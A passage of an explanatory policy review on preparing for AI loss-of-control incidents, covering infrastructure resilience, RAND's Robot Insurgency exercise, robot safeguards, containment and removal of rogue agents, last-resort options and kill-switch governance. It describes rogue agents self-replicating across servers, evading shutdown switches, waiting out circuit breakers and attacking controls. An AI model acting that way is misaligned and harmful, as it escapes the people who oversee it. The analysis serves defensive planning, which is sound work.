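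Satellite links, a tempting alternative, can also be hacked. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used one satellite company's network. The attack also cut off the remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines, mostly in Germany. The turbines kept turning because they could run by themselves.

A backup gives much less protection if it shares a flaw with the system it replaces. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of disabling the main system and a 10% chance of disabling the backup. If the two are independent, the chance of losing both is 1%. If there is a 50% chance that whatever disables the first also disables the second, the chance of losing both rises to 5.5%. A second copy of the same product therefore adds little protection. A hand-operated switch or a shortwave radio may be worse in every other way, but it is unlikely to fail for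 the same reason as a computer network.

### A week's food, water and cash

Households can reduce the need for emergency deliveries in the first few days by storing water. A city of a million people needs about 3 million litres of drinking water a day, or 100 tanker lorries of 30,000 litres each. If half the households had stored enough for a week, the city would need only 50 tankers a day that week and could send the other 50 to hospitals.

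European governments have started asking people to keep emergency supplies at home. In November 2024 Sweden began sending every household a booklet that advises people to prepare to manage for a week. The European Commission's preparedness strategy of March 2025 encourages people to store enough for at least 72 hours, and the Netherlands sent out its own booklet that winter. These campaigns are mostly about war and bad weather, but the advice would be the same for an attack by AI. Booklets cost little, but families who live in small flats or have no money to spare will find the advice harder to follow, so governments would need to keep stores for them.

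Cash is useful when card payments fail, if shops accept it and can open their tills. In 2025 the Dutch central bank advised people to keep €70 in cash for each adult and €30 for each child. Sweden, where few people use cash, has worked on offline payments instead. Its central bank set 1 July 2026 as the deadline for letting people buy food, medicine and fuel by card without a connection. The terminal needs a charged battery, and because it stores the purchase and sends it to the bank later, somebody has to bear the loss if the account is empty.

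Jackson also suggests that people who let an AI agent manage their money keep a second account that the agent can't reach. They could then still pay their bills if the agent emptied or locked the first one.

### Preparing for a year

No household can store a year's water, and very few would store a year's food, but a government could stockpile grain. At about $4 a bushel, enough corn to feed one person for a year costs around $35. For everyone in the United States, that comes to about $12 billion, not including storage. Finland already keeps enough emergency grain to last its people about nine months.

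After that, people would need resilient foods, which they can still produce when normal farming or industry has failed. Foods that need working factories, such as protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, would be of little use in a long blackout. Governments would do better to prepare for farming with little fuel or fertiliser, using beans, potatoes, stored seed and draught animals. Wood could replace some diesel. During the Second World War, hundreds of thousands of European vehicles ran on gas from burning wood.

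Cuba had to try some of this in the 1990s, when the collapse of the Soviet Union cut off most of its fuel and fertiliser. Farmers went back to oxen, and people in Havana grew vegetables on empty plots. Adults lost about 5 kilograms on average, but there was no mass starvation. Cuba still had a working government, some electricity and imported food, so a total collapse would be much worse. The transition took years. A country could make the change faster by testing these methods on a few farms in each region, storing the right seed and printing the instructions. These measures would be cheap compared with a grain reserve.

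### What pays off without an AI attack

Jackson makes a broader case for resilience. He expects AI accidents to become normal, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. He thinks prevention is still worthwhile but won't be enough. He argues that countries that cope well with the accidents will keep more of AI's benefits, and might overtake rivals that developed advanced AI first. In his illustration, a runner-up whose AI accidents cost 5% less eventually overtakes the winner. The numbers are invented, and a real advantage that small might take decades to matter.

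His more practical argument is that most of these measures work even when nobody knows who attacked. RAND has often found in its crisis exercises that governments hesitate because they can't tell whether the cause is a hostile state, a criminal or an AI acting alone, but a spare transformer is useful in every case. Many of the measures also help against older dangers, just as some precautions taken against terrorism after 2001 turned out to help in other emergencies.

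The table applies the scheme of Bernardi and colleagues to the measures and adds the conditions they weaken.

| Measure | Type | Condition it weakens | Use in a year-long outage | Use without an AI attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate control networks | Avoid, defend | Access, persistence | Declines as software ages | Ordinary hackers |
| Mechanical safety limits | Defend | Destructive capacity | High | Faults and mistakes |
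| Manual control | Remedy | Persistence, failed recovery | Limited by trained staff | Software failures |
| Islands and black-start plants | Defend, remedy | Destructive capacity, failed recovery | High with local water, sun or wind | Any large blackout |
| Spare transformers | Remedy | Failed recovery | High until they run out | Storms and old equipment |
| Household stores and cash | Remedy | Failed recovery | Almost none | Storms, floods and card failures |
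| Farming without industry | Remedy | Failed recovery | High | Rare: war or a trade cut-off |

None of these measures directly removes the first condition, a reason to attack. They might weaken that reason for a state, because it gains little by threatening a grid that would be running again in a day.

Taking control devices off the internet, practising black starts and keeping a week's supplies at home are worthwhile even to someone who dismisses the AI scenarios, because storms, criminals and software faults will continue to cause outages. Jackson cites an estimate that the faulty CrowdStrike update alone cost about $13 billion worldwide, nearly 170 times the budget of the Plum Island programme.

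That argument is much weaker for the measures that would matter most in a year-long outage. Jackson deliberately sets aside the most extreme scenarios, and his case for resilience rests on frequent accidents that fall short of a catastrophe. Ordinary disasters almost never leave a rich country without industry for a year, so a utility or government that plans from experience will buy only generators and bottled water. Seed stocks, printed repair manuals and workshops that can rebuild electrical equipment without imported parts would need separate funding, from people who accept that they will probably never use them.

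## Stopping hijacked machines and rogue agents during an attack

Grain stores and spare transformers would help people survive an attack, but they wouldn't end it. During the attack, officials would have to decide which machines, data centres and networks to switch off, probably before they knew who was attacking. RAND simulated this situation four times in 2025, in an exercise called Robot Insurgency.

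### The Robot Insurgency exercise

In each two-hour run, Smith and colleagues asked the participants to play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior group that advises the president in a crisis. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials, including seven at the most senior level, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, while nine of the 12 people in the third were junior analysts.

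The story began with a huge cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the United States, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the participants learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They didn't communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted.

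The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war, which would require a rapid mobilisation to discourage further moves around Taiwan. For an attack by terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that ideally included China. Against a rogue agent, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States can't easily threaten China and ask for its help in the same week, so if it wrongly blamed China at the start, it could lose the partner it needed most.

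The participants therefore looked for measures worth taking whoever was responsible. They chose to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. They called these "no-regret" options, but the label fits isolation less well, because cutting off a suspect data centre could also interrupt access to a hospital's records or a bank's payments.

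All four groups wanted to switch off infected machines, and found that the government had poor means of doing so. It would need to know which cyber-physical systems were in use and be able to reach the companies that make and run them, many of them abroad. The participants also lacked:

- a list of the infrastructure most in need of disconnection
- experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model, since most of them work for AI companies
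- a way to tell an accident from an attack
- communications that the agents could not have compromised
- backup systems for finance, food and health care
- weapons against the agents themselves

Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous robots. Others feared that people would smash machines the country needed for its recovery.

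Many participants in the RAND exercise thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. That judgement depends heavily on the script, in which the agents were everywhere before anyone identified them. The exercise is good evidence of how officials reason and which options they want but don't have, but not of how likely such an attack is, because RAND decided in advance that it would happen.

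### Robots that can do less harm

Losing control of a robot is less dangerous if the robot can't do much. Vermeer and colleagues describe three layers of safeguards in their RAND paper on the threat from hijacked robots. Designers make the machine fail safely, security rules protect it from tampering and hacking, and laws on liability, standards and bans deal with the remaining risks.

A robot that malfunctions should go somewhere harmless and wait, such as the corner of a room or the side of a road. Drones can't simply stop, so their priorities should be to avoid people, avoid critical infrastructure and reach a safe place to land, in that order. Vermeer and colleagues would require robots to carry a receiver that lets authorised people trigger this kind of shutdown by radio. Some participants in the exercise thought a shutdown switch would have to be built into the hardware, because a hijacked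 robot might ignore a command sent to its software.

Vermeer and colleagues also want manufacturers to build specialised robots and give each one only the hardware its job requires. A hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. A garden robot can have a slow motor, a care robot a weak grip, and neither needs a computer powerful enough to run an advanced AI model. These limits are physical, like the waterworks pump that is too small to deliver a poisonous dose, so an attacker can't remove them with new software.

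Another proposal is for robots to accept updates only through a cable at an approved charging station. This would make it much harder to hijack a whole fleet by radio, but it would not help if the attacker had broken into the manufacturer, because the corrupted update would also arrive through the cable.

Some of the suggested bans would be easy to accept, because hardly anyone needs an armed household robot or a robot cleaner in the Oval Office. Restrictions are harder to accept for the civilian robot that Vermeer and colleagues fear most, one with free movement, skilful hands and an AGI on board. They suggest banning it in some sensitive places, but it is also the most valuable kind. People would buy it because it could do many different jobs, such as cooking, cleaning and repairing a boiler, and the same versatility would let it do many kinds of damage.

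They conclude that few, if any, broad restrictions would avoid harming a country's competitiveness, and that the benefits of robots outweigh the risks in most settings. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because malicious builders would ignore it, honest companies might design around its wording, and inspectors could not check millions of machines. The best argument for acting early is that there are still few humanoids, so changing the designs is cheap.

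### Containing agents, then removing them

Rogue software is harder to find than a robot, and switching off the machine it runs on may only interrupt it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) therefore separates containment from neutralisation. Containment cuts off what agents need to act, such as data centres, networks, factories or electricity. Neutralisation removes the agents, and it has to happen before people restore what they cut off, or the attack will start again.

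Missing a few copies of a rogue agent during a clean-up could undo the whole effort. Removing 99.9% of 10,000 copies would leave ten. If those doubled every hour, close to the copying speed in Palisade's experiments, there would be 10,000 again in about ten hours, provided the same weaknesses were still open. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" until engineers have checked them.

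The right way to contain agents depends on whether they are resisting. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that can be reset quickly, like the five-second pause that helped to end the market crash of May 2010. An adversary would adapt and wait out a pause, so officials would instead take increasingly severe steps, each with approval from a higher level of government, and keep every step in force until they had verified that it had worked.

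The mildest steps affect no more than one data centre. The next group includes cutting networks, closing clusters of data centres and disabling robots. The most severe are government shutdowns of electricity and industry, which Gruetzemacher expects would disrupt food, water and medicine for billions of people. At GovAI's estimate of $143 per person per day, cutting off all 340 million Americans for a week would do about $340 billion of damage. That is roughly the damage Amodei feared from a botnet, so a national blackout could make sense only against agents that threatened something much worse.

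Automatic systems are particularly unsuited to such a decision. If a real attack on this scale came once in 20 years and an automatic detector gave a false alarm on one day in a thousand, the detector would shut down the country by mistake about seven times for every real attack. Gruetzemacher generally wants people to make this decision, but allows for an automatic trigger with an extreme threshold in case an AI has already disabled the people in charge.

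Gruetzemacher also wants circuit breakers to fail safe, meaning that they disconnect the system if someone tampers with them. That is a good rule for a data centre, but it could be disastrous for a power station, because an attacker could cause a blackout just by tampering with the breaker.

Resilience makes all these steps easier to take. A president who knows that hospitals and waterworks can run for a month without outside networks will be more willing to cut those networks. Gruetzemacher thinks resilience would also deter a misaligned AI by making it less sure of winning. But it might instead lead the AI to stay hidden longer, or to attack the switches first.

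### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three things the United States might do quickly, by itself and with global effect, if containment fails and hostile agents spread around the world.

The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take about 150 weapons. The attack might wreck the grid but leave many of the AI's chips intact, because long power lines collect the pulse while buildings weaken it, and those that house large computing facilities may weaken it especially well. It would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers. Even if they held their fire, the United States would have risked causing the long blackout it was trying to prevent.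 Vermeer doubts that this is viable, and it is hard to see why anyone would choose it over cutting the power to particular data centres.

A more moderate-sounding option is to shut down the internet, which has no central switch. The government would need to control many organisations at once, a large share of them foreign, or disconnect equipment at hundreds of sites. The easiest part to disable is probably the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, but it exists for human convenience, and a capable agent could use the numbers directly. Disabling it might therefore stop people from coordinating without stopping the agents.

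Shutting down the internet would also disrupt payments, traffic control, emergency services and some industrial control systems. A partial shutdown could still help by slowing the agents' spread, but it would not delete any copies, and engineers would have to find them without using the internet.

The third option is to use other AI programs against the rogue agent. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would break into computers, modify themselves to survive there, multiply and use up the computing power the agent needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would find the agent and delete it. These programs would do less harm than a pulse or an internet shutdown, and Vermeer thinks they are more likely to work, though they remain highly speculative. The vermin would clog computers that hospitals and utilities also use. Their makers could include an off switch, but the rogue agent might find it.

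A program built to hunt a rogue agent would have a large advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the agent had to find hardware where it could. But the program might need almost as much freedom as the agent, in which case people could lose control of both. Gruetzemacher would use such programs only for the clean-up, because they can't immediately cut off an agent's electricity or network access.

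Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and that prevention is therefore essential. The study leaves out local measures, such as isolating part of a network, and shutdowns that governments have agreed on in advance. Its results are a strong reason not to wait until agents are everywhere, but they don't rule out an earlier response working. Vermeer expects that countries that had planned together could carry out many local shutdowns at once, with less damage than any single global action.

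### What was ready by December 2026

| Preparation | In place | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency plans | AI incidents in China's national emergency plan, and guidelines for AI companies there | A US federal response plan and agreed thresholds for an emergency |
| Incident reporting | Laws in California and New York, and an EU code | A plan for what follows a report |
| Rapid attribution | Investigations that take weeks or months | Reliable answers within days |
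| US–China crisis contact | An agreement to set up a channel | Who answers, and what happens next |
| Limits on AI in weapons command | National policies and a US–China statement on nuclear weapons | A treaty |

Emergency planners first have to agree on what counts as a loss of control. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that governments had no common way to recognise one and no clear threshold for treating it as an emergency. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety group Apollo Research, warn that loose definitions could produce false alarms and hide real warnings. They propose three grades. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage but can still be contained at a high cost, and "strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction.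 The Hugging Face break-in would probably count as a deviation. An emergency plan could make the most difference in a bounded loss of control.

The United States has no federal plan for what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold, according to The Future Society, a policy organisation. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that the Trump administration could favour innovation over regulation and still prepare for an AI emergency. China has made more formal preparations. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that the country's national plan of February 2025 lists AI security beside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September set out four levels of severity and cover each stage from prevention to recovery. But the paper also finds that Chinese rules mostly address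 harmful content and ordinary security, and that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped.

California gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents, and the EU code allows two days after serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. In Palisade's test, an agent copied itself through servers in four countries in under three hours. Reports filed on these deadlines would come too late to stop the first spread, but they could still warn other companies and governments.

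Developers' reports could also be the quickest way to establish who or what was behind an attack. Polish investigators needed more than three months to learn how hackers had entered one heating plant, and experts still disagree about who was behind the wider attack. METR's investigators took six days to reconstruct much of the Hugging Face break-in, but they were working at OpenAI's offices with its transcripts. If a developer quickly admits that an attack came from its own agents, officials have less reason to suspect a foreign army. The EU code encourages developers to report by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

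The exercise's participants wanted a private channel to China for this kind of crisis, and in September 2026 the US and China agreed to create one. The White House announced it at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, along with a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed both the next day. The governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). But the summit produced no formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out.

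The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to use the dialogue to share methods of testing AI and set up direct alerts about serious incidents. In mid-November, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). When the presidents met in Shenzhen two days later, Trump opposed global rules on AI and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

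A crisis line works only if someone answers. After American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Regular test calls and named staff would make that less likely, and neither requires a treaty. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that international bodies could also extend their existing arrangements. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could use its crisis procedures if AI caused a market shock.

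Limits on AI in weapons command matter most in the first week of a crisis like RAND's, when officials suspect a rival and don't yet know that it is innocent. In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, where a mistake would be worst. The promise doesn't cover drones, conventional missiles or cyber-weapons, any of which could start a war that leads to such a decision.

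### Switches in the wrong hands

An attacker could use a switch that stops every robot in a country to harm that country. In 2010 the security researchers Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria similarly warned that an attacker could cut off power to millions of homes through the remote off switches in Britain's planned electricity meters. An attacker needs only the right command to stop a robot, which takes less skill than making it do something complicated. If that command stopped every driverless car where it was, ambulances couldn't get through.

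The people with lawful control of a switch may misuse it too. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off nearly all internet access for about five days to weaken protests. In 2023 Polish researchers reported that software in trains made by Newag had disabled the trains after independent workshops serviced them, although Newag denied responsibility. Two groups in Smith and colleagues' exercise discussed how shutdown switches could threaten security and civil rights.

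One remedy is to divide control of the switch among several keyholders. Suppose each keyholder has a 1% chance each year of losing the key to a thief and a 5% chance of being out of reach in an emergency. With a single keyholder, the switch has a 1% chance each year of being open to misuse and a 5% chance of being unavailable when needed. If any two of three keyholders must agree, those chances fall to about 0.03% and 0.7%. This assumes that the keyholders are independent. The arrangement would be much less safe if all three used the same telephone network or answered to the same president.

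Governments could also limit how many machines any one command can stop. With separate keys for each manufacturer and region, a stolen key would stop only some of the machines, though responding to a real attack would take longer. A physical switch on each machine is the hardest to abuse from a distance, but someone has to be next to the machine to use it.

A kill switch can't stop a machine if the owner has removed the switch. The Kill Switch Act covers only AI firms' own systems. It would help if an agent were running on its developer's servers, as OpenAI's agents were in July, but not if someone else had downloaded an open model and was running it on rented chips.
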